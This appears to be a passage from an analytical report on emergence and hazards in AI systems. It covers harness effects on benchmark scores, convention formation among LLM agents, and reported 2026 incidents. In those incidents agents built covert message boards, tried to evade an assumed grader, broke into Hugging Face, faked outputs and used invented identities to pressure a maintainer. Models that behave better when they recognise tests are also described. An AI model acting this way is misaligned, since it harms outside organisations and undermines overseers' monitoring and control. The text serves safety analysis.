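The same arithmetic underlies an older dispute over whether large language models acquire abilities suddenly. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) traces the dispute to 2022, when Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On a test of three-digit addition, a model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable values) scored 1 percent, one with 13 billion scored 8 percent, and one with 175 billion scored 80 percent.

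Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that some of these jumps disappear under a more gradual measure. Suppose an answer has ten digits and counts as correct only if every digit is right. As accuracy per digit rises from 70 to 80, 90 and 99 percent, the share of correct answers rises from 3 to 11, 35 and 90 percent. Scoring only whole answers would therefore make steady progress on single digits look like a new ability. According to Krakauer and colleagues, other studies have questioned how many of the jumps this explains.

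Sinha and colleagues later applied the argument to long tasks. In the 32-step example, when accuracy on each step rises from 96.3 to 98.4 percent, the length of task that a model completes half the time grows from about 18 steps to about 43. A developer who wants warning of a hazardous ability should therefore measure accuracy on individual steps as well as completion of the whole task. But if the harm requires the whole task, the jump in completion is real under either measure.

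Krakauer and colleagues argue that neither a jump nor surprise is enough for emergence. They want evidence of a new organization inside the model that permits a simpler description of how it works. They point out that a program may do nothing useful until its last component is in place, but the resulting jump doesn't make its function emergent.

Their standard suits a study of how language models work, but a safety tester can rarely apply it, and an ability can be dangerous without meeting it. Their remark about the last component is more useful here. When an agent that can read private files gains a tool for sending data, it goes from being unable to leak those files to being fully able to in one step. Spera's rules predict that change exactly, so it is simple emergence in Maier's terms.

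Developers forecast abilities that appear with scale by extrapolating from smaller models. But a small model is not part of a larger one, so comparing the two does not show whether a whole can do something its parts cannot. To forecast abilities that come from combination, developers have to ask what each existing part contributes and what the parts make possible together. Scale and combination can both contribute at once, as in Jones and colleagues' experiments, where a combination of models became more successful after a more capable model replaced one of its members.

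### The same model with different software

An AI model can also gain capability from software that has no skill of its own. The software that connects a model to a task, often called a harness, determines what the model sees and how much of its earlier work it keeps. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows how much this can matter. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions, and GPT-6 Astra is a model that OpenAI released in September 2026.

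ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested the model with two harnesses. Its standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, using features that OpenAI designed for its models. The best scores were 62.7 percent with the standard harness and 99.9 percent with the other.

Those two scores came from different reasoning settings. At the highest setting, the scores were 62.7 and 98.6 percent, and at the low setting they were 17.5 and 98.0 percent. Going from no extra reasoning to the maximum added 27.5 points with the standard harness but only about 2 with the other. The effects of the harness and the reasoning setting are therefore not additive, and a tester who measured one without varying the other would misjudge both.

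Someone could have predicted the direction of the change, because OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described a similar effect for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, about five weeks before. They could not have predicted the size from that result, since a score of 62.7 percent cannot triple.

The result shows that a low score may reflect the harness rather than the model. Because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, it does not show how much a harness would improve a model's performance on a hazardous task. AISI also warns that its shorter cyber tasks understate what models can do because, to compare models over time, it uses simple software and limits how much text they can process. A developer who finds a model safe in one harness has tested only that combination, and a customer may use the model in a different harness.

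### A grade for each prediction target

Grading these hazards on Maier's scale requires trials instead of an ordinary simulation. The trials run the real AI model in an artificial environment, so they avoid errors that a description of the model could introduce. They still leave out anything missing from the environment. The table lists the grades, based on the evidence available by autumn 2026.

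| Hazard | That it is possible | Its conditions | How often it occurs | One particular occurrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent uses its tools for a forbidden action | Simple | Simple for the tools needed, weak for the model's compliance | Weak in trials, unknown in ordinary use | Weak for Haiku 4.5 when asked directly, otherwise untested |
| Two models together do what neither does alone | Simple | Weak | Weak | Untested |
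| A model completes the 32-step attack | Simple | Weak | Weak, with wide margins | Strong |
| A harness greatly raises a model's scores | Weak | Weak | Weak | Untested |

"Unknown" and "untested" mark gaps in the evidence and are not grades. For example, Wang and colleagues cannot say how often ordinary users install a risky pair and then make a request that leads to harm. Measuring this would require records of real use, which the agents' owners have but skill developers do not.

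The frequency grades apply only to the versions tested. A test of the April checkpoint would not have predicted the rate AISI reported for its successor in May, and a customer's test results could become outdated in the same way when a provider updates a rented model. The record of each grade should therefore name the model version, harness, tools and compute limit.

The 32-step attack is strongly emergent for any single attempt, because the same model on the same network sometimes completed the attack and sometimes did not, and AISI reports no condition that separates success from failure. If every failed attempt turned out to have stopped at the same step, the grade might change to weak, and defenders would learn which step to protect.

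Defenders can estimate the chance that at least one attempt will succeed without predicting which one. At a 30 percent success rate, three independent attempts have a 66 percent chance of at least one success if the target does not respond to the failures. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. On a defended network, defenders might stop the model after its first failure, so the success rate from the trials could be far too high there.

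## Classifying hazards that come from many interacting AI agents

Someone who joins a few models and tools can at least list the combinations to test. Large groups of AI agents are harder to test this way, because an agent's behavior depends on what it has already encountered. A thousand copies of one model start out identical but begin to differ after their first exchanges, so testing one new copy may reveal little about how the group will behave.

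### A preference that new agents do not have

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, studied this in groups of 24 agents, all running the same language model. At each step, two randomly chosen agents each picked a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent had a record of its last five encounters and was told to maximize its own points. The instructions did not mention a group, and agents received no reward for group-wide agreement.

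The groups agreed on a single letter with all four models in the experiment, within 15 rounds for all but the oldest. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement. An older mathematical model called the naming game had predicted this kind of result. In that model, agents use their memory of earlier encounters to guess what the next partner will choose.

The naming game also predicts that each of the ten letters will win equally often, about four times in 40 runs. In fact, some letters won much more often than others, and the most frequent winners differed from one language model to another.

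One possible reason is that every agent prefers the winning letter from the start. This happened when the list included A, which new agents overwhelmingly chose. But Ashery and colleagues also found that groups favored one letter even where new agents had no detectable preference. When the only letters were Q and M, new agents running Llama 3.1 chose M in 50.8 percent of 10,000 trials, which is consistent with chance, but groups of these agents still favored M.

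The preference for M first appears in an agent's third encounter. An agent that has failed to match its partner twice, playing M and then Q, next picks M 84.8 percent of the time. An agent that also failed twice but played Q and then M picks Q only 45.1 percent of the time. Without a preference, the two figures would be the same. Averaged over the eight most likely histories, the chance of choosing M is 56.3 percent.

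That small lead is enough to decide the outcome. If two agents each choose M 56.3 percent of the time, they agree on M in about 32 percent of encounters and on Q in about 19 percent. Agents almost always repeat a letter that has just succeeded, so M's lead grows with each round.

An engineer could therefore find the preference without running a group, by giving a single agent different made-up histories. This is manageable with two letters, which allow 4⁵ = 1,024 possible records of five encounters. Ten letters allow ten billion, so the practical way to find out which records occur is to run the group.

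### How few agents can overturn a convention

Once a group had agreed on a letter, Ashery and colleagues added agents that always played the other letter. Theoretical models suggest that such a minority must make up 10 to 40 percent of a group to change its convention, and experiments with people support a figure of about 25 percent.

In groups of AI agents, the share that had to hold out for the new letter to make the group switch ranged from 2 percent (1 agent of 48) to 67 percent (16 of 24), which is a majority. Some groups running Llama 3.1 switched from the less favored letter to the favored one without any such agents.

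The size of the minority needed depends on the language model and on which letter the group starts with, so a safe margin measured for one model may not hold for another. For most of the models, the new letter had to win within 30 rounds to count, so a smaller minority might succeed with more time.

### The attack on Hugging Face

A much larger group of agents caused real damage in July 2026. OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, could hack software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone. Many of them found one another and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets.

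OpenAI let two staff members of METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, examine its records for six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents sent over 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board that nobody had authorized. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

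The agents were isolated from each other except that they all fetched software from the same internal service. Some discovered that they could leave text there for others to read, which made the service a hidden channel. The coordination would have looked like spooky emergence to an engineer who did not know about the channel.

Agents looked for such workarounds mostly when they were stuck. According to OpenAI's own technical report on the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks (22 percent) had not been solved by any model, but these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

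Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the correct answers without doing the tasks. They did not simply submit these answers, because they assumed in their written reasoning that an automatic grader would read the record of their work and reject answers they had obtained improperly. Hundreds of agents were trying to get around this grader, and the attack on Hugging Face was mainly a search for information about how the grading worked. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI used no such grader.

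This behavior is emergent because the agents divided the work. Their number alone would not make it emergent, since 700 agents could have carried out 700 separate attacks. One agent found working login details and posted them for the others. It also found a way to read data from Hugging Face's servers. A second agent then reproduced the method and shared it, and hundreds more dropped other projects to join in. In related projects, some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that could help only the others. Wijk and colleagues judge that the group achieved things that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, even if it ran for a very long time.

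The share of agents that joined the attack depends on which agents one counts. The 700 attackers were about 58 percent of the agents that used the board over five days, but many of those agents had stopped running before the attack began. Of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack, more than 90 percent joined. The attackers were at most a few percent of all the agents that OpenAI launched. The share of active agents is the most useful figure for predicting what an agent will do once it finds such a board, and the share of all launched agents is the most useful for predicting how many will find one and join in.

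These findings have unusual weaknesses. The investigators had too much material to read, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation, and found that those agents made errors. They could not run the research model. About 7 percent of the records they examined also contained outputs that the agents had faked, although every fake they found was a small and obvious test. Unlike the cars in a traffic simulation, capable agents may be able to edit the results, so an engineer who experiments with them has to keep records that they cannot reach.

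### What people could have foreseen

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Lewis Hammond and colleagues, February 2025) describes three ways groups of AI agents can fail. In miscoordination, agents with compatible goals get in each other's way. In conflict, agents with different goals harm each other or miss chances to cooperate. In collusion, agents cooperate when people do not want them to. It also lists seven risk factors: information asymmetries, network effects, selection pressures, destabilizing dynamics, commitment problems, emergent agency and multi-agent security.

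The Hugging Face attack is a clear case of collusion. It also fits emergent agency, in which a group acquires abilities or goals that its members lack, and multi-agent security, which covers attacks and vulnerabilities that arise from interactions between agents. People had therefore foreseen this kind of event 17 months before it happened. But categories this broad would also fit many other events, and OpenAI could not have learned from them which service to watch or which tasks to remove.

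OpenAI had much more specific evidence. The main events before the attack were these:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 8 | An agent with a task it cannot complete tries to break out through the shared service |
| May 12 | Another stuck agent leaves a note there asking other agents for a missing file |
| May 26 | Agents reach the internet through the service, and an internal team notices both this and the message board at around this time |
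| June 27 | After a security alert, staff trace the activity to ExploitGym agents using a message board, but do not stop the run |
| July 4 to 6 | Agent activity overloads the service, and OpenAI replaces it, which erases the board |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes the tests |
| July 8 | Agents build a new board |
| July 11 to 13 | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |

OpenAI describes the incident as a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", in which impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents combined. The attack may have been rare, but agents rebuilt the board within a day of the first new runs, even though OpenAI had closed the routes they were known to have used. In *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), Axios reads the technical report as evidence that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes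 that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

The answer also depends on what the observer knew. The title of *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, an essay by one of the outside investigators, shows that even a specialist in AI risk did not expect the event. The staff who traced the June alert had less reason to be surprised by another board. The leaders responsible for incident response, who had to make the prediction, did not know about the first board or did not understand what it meant, so they could not use it as evidence.

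By the end of June, OpenAI had enough evidence to predict that agents could communicate through the service, and that those with impossible tasks were likely to try. It had little basis for estimating how often a board would lead to an attack on another company. Nobody could have predicted that agents would attack Hugging Face on July 11, but the target was not entirely arbitrary, because agents in unrelated training runs had already used exposed Hugging Face login details in May.

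### Ten runs out of 122

The Hugging Face attack happened once, so it gives almost no information about how often such attacks happen. A smaller incident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives more. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which agents based on seven models tried to solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network. The agents had open access to the internet, and AISI had switched off the developers' misuse filters.

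In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several identities to pressure the person whose approval was needed. That person refused. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

Agents misbehaved in 10 of the experiment's 122 runs, or 8.2 percent. If the runs were independent, the 95 percent confidence interval would be about 4.5 to 14.4 percent. This estimate is hard to apply outside the experiment.

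One reason is that it mixes very different models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 actions and 43 of the runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two actions, both in one of its 35 runs. If each run used a single model, agents misbehaved in nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs (21 percent), one of the 35 Sol runs (3 percent), and none of the remaining 44. At those rates, 122 runs would have included about 26 with misbehavior if all had used Mythos 5, and three or four if all had used Sol. By the 3/n rule, the 44 clean runs are compatible with a rate of up to about 7 percent.

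The runs were also not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. If this dependence made the 122 runs only as informative as 61 independent ones, the interval would widen to about 3.6 to 17.8 percent. The rate could also change over time. Later runs might not have shown the behavior being counted if AISI had removed the leftover material, while a longer series might have accumulated more of it.

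Finally, the conditions were unusual. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the challenge within the permitted scope, though agents also misbehaved in runs where they had what they needed. Everyday users usually have the filters switched on and rarely ask a model to hack a network, so multiplying 8.2 percent by the number of everyday sessions would give a meaningless number.

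Evidence about one group of agents may not carry over to another group with a similar goal. During the Hugging Face attack, one agent asked the board whether to email a researcher for access to data. Another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating people to get around security), and the first agent dropped it. AISI's agents had an equally difficult task, and one of them practiced social engineering for an extended period.

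### When a model recognizes a test

Unlike a steel cable being tested for a bridge, a language model may respond to signs that it is in a test. If it does, its behavior in a simulation no longer represents its behavior in the real system.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, reported that models' written reasoning often mentioned the possibility of a test. Models took fewer covert actions when they recognized the test than when they did not, and the two organizations had evidence that this awareness was a cause of the better behavior.

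Suppose, for example, that a model takes a forbidden action in 10 percent of the runs it classifies as real use and in 1 percent of those it classifies as tests. If it correctly identifies four tests out of five, testers will measure a rate of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.8 percent. If the next version identifies 19 out of 20, they will measure about 1.5 percent and may conclude that the model has become safer, although its behavior in real use has not changed. More test runs would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

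The incidents of 2026 do not show how large this effect is in practice. AISI describes the evidence as mixed and cannot yet say when its agents recognized that they were dealing with real people, or to what extent they thought the situation was fictional. An agent that mistakes the real world for a test could also behave worse, because it may treat the people it deceives as part of the exercise.

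Tests can also exaggerate a hazard by leaving out the software and standing instructions that customers get with a model. After the attack, OpenAI measured how often a model compromises systems outside the scope of its ExploitGym task. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with that software and those instructions, which encourage it to stay within bounds. Both settings were tests, so the comparison does not show how the model behaves when it believes its work is real.

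A harmless experiment may still use an agent that differs from the deployed one. Ashery and colleagues asked each model to predict a player's next choice and treated the prediction as the player's move. A model that makes its own choices in a real negotiation might respond differently to the same history.

### Testing a population in stages

Simulated agents may be an imperfect guide, so developers can move toward real use gradually and check their predictions at each step. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, a 2025 report from the Australian research organization Gradient Institute, recommends this for organizations that control all their agents. These organizations would start with simulations, make the tests more realistic, and expose other people to possible harm only in small steps. At each stage, they would compare evidence such as benchmarks, observations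 of the agents at work, and deliberate attempts to make them fail.

Staged testing suits the experiment on conventions well. Developers could give single agents made-up histories, then run small groups, and then larger ones with a few stubborn agents added. Each stage would cost little and could not hurt anyone. Staged testing has more serious limitations for the kind of behavior that led to the Hugging Face attack.

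A small trial can easily miss behavior that a single agent can start. Suppose each agent has a one-in-10,000 chance of starting a message board, and many others will join once it exists. A trial with 100 agents has about a 1 percent chance of producing a board. With 20,000 agents, the chance is about 86 percent. Making each agent a hundred times less likely to start one reduces this to 2 percent, but the chance returns to 86 percent if the number of agents grows a hundredfold. A safer model can therefore be as dangerous as its predecessor if developers run many more copies of it.

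A trial can also be too short. The agents found a way into Hugging Face's servers more than two days after they began exchanging messages. A one-day trial with the full number of agents would have revealed the board but not the attack. Developers therefore need to treat the early signs as a reason to stop, without waiting to see what they lead to.

The larger problem is that both incidents happened during early tests, which are supposed to be safe, before anyone had decided to release the agents in those configurations. OpenAI's agents broke through the barriers around them, while AISI had deliberately given its agents access to the internet. A full-size trial is safe only if its barriers would hold against all the agents working together to break them. AISI now plans to justify internet access case by case and to limit in advance what an agent could do if it exceeded its task.

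Monitoring can shorten the time between the first sign and the response. OpenAI says its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, since 53 agents had already posted 1,188 messages within three hours of the board's first message. But OpenAI made the estimate after it knew what to look for. Wijk and colleagues found no case in which an agent alerted a human, and only three to six in which one considered it.

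An alert is useful only if someone acts on it. In June, OpenAI's staff found the message board and let the run continue. The company now expects its teams to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. Setting such a rule before a trial begins makes people less likely to explain away the evidence the trial was meant to produce.

### The grades and their rivals

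The table grades each behavior on the evidence available by autumn 2026, using the same method as for hazards from smaller combinations of models and tools. The last column gives the strongest alternative to classifying it as emergent from the group.

| Behavior | That it is possible | Its conditions | How often it occurs | One particular occurrence | Strongest rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A group agrees on one letter | Simple | Simple | Simple | Simple | Recall of published experiments |
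| A group favors a letter that new agents do not | Weak | Weak | Weak | Strong with ten letters | A property of one agent with a memory |
| A minority overturns a convention | Simple | Weak | Weak | Untested | Drift toward a letter the model favors anyway |
| Isolated agents build a message board | Simple | Weak | Unknown | Untested | A habit learned in training |
| The board leads to an attack on another company | Simple | Untested | Unknown | Untested | An ordinary security failure |
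| Agents act against outsiders, as at AISI | Simple | Weak for the choice of model, otherwise unknown | Provisionally weak for that mix of runs | Strong | Behavior of a single agent |

The first rival explanation is data leakage. Language models learn from text that may include descriptions of similar experiments with people, so they may be reproducing the known result, and critics argue that the experiment on conventions cannot rule this out. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) responds to this criticism and accepts that more work is needed. Leakage could well explain why the agents agree on a letter, but it is a poor explanation for why different models favor different letters, or why an agent that has failed twice treats M and Q differently, because it's hard to see which published experiment a model could have copied this from.

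The preference for M is emergent, although it can be found in a very small part of the group. The second rival view is harder to dismiss, because the preference can seem to belong to the individual agent if one agent with a suitable history already prefers M. But an agent acquires such a history only by meeting others, so in Ryan's terms, the smallest set that produces the preference has to include an agent, its partners and at least two encounters.

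Good evidence suggests that training contributed to the message board. OpenAI found that its models had occasionally learned to use improvised channels during training, and that training had then reinforced the habit. The research model had also trained during the weeks when the first board existed. One interpretation is that each copy brought the habit with it, so the board on July 8 was not emergent. But the habit came from earlier agents that had found each other's notes, so it is still a group behavior if the system is defined to include the training period. The first interpretation suggests retraining the model, and the second suggests separating the agents. A developer who is unsure which is right can do both.

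The attack on Hugging Face was also a security failure. Agents got in through software flaws and exposed login details, and staff did not act on warnings. These failures do not explain why hundreds of agents gave up other work to help, and an audit that considered only one attacker at a time would have underestimated what they could do.

The rival classification fits most of AISI's cases better. Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, which needed the internet and people to deceive, but no other agents. Only the reuse of accounts and messages from earlier runs required more than one agent. Isolating the runs from each other would have prevented that reuse, but a lone agent could still have tried to plant malicious code.
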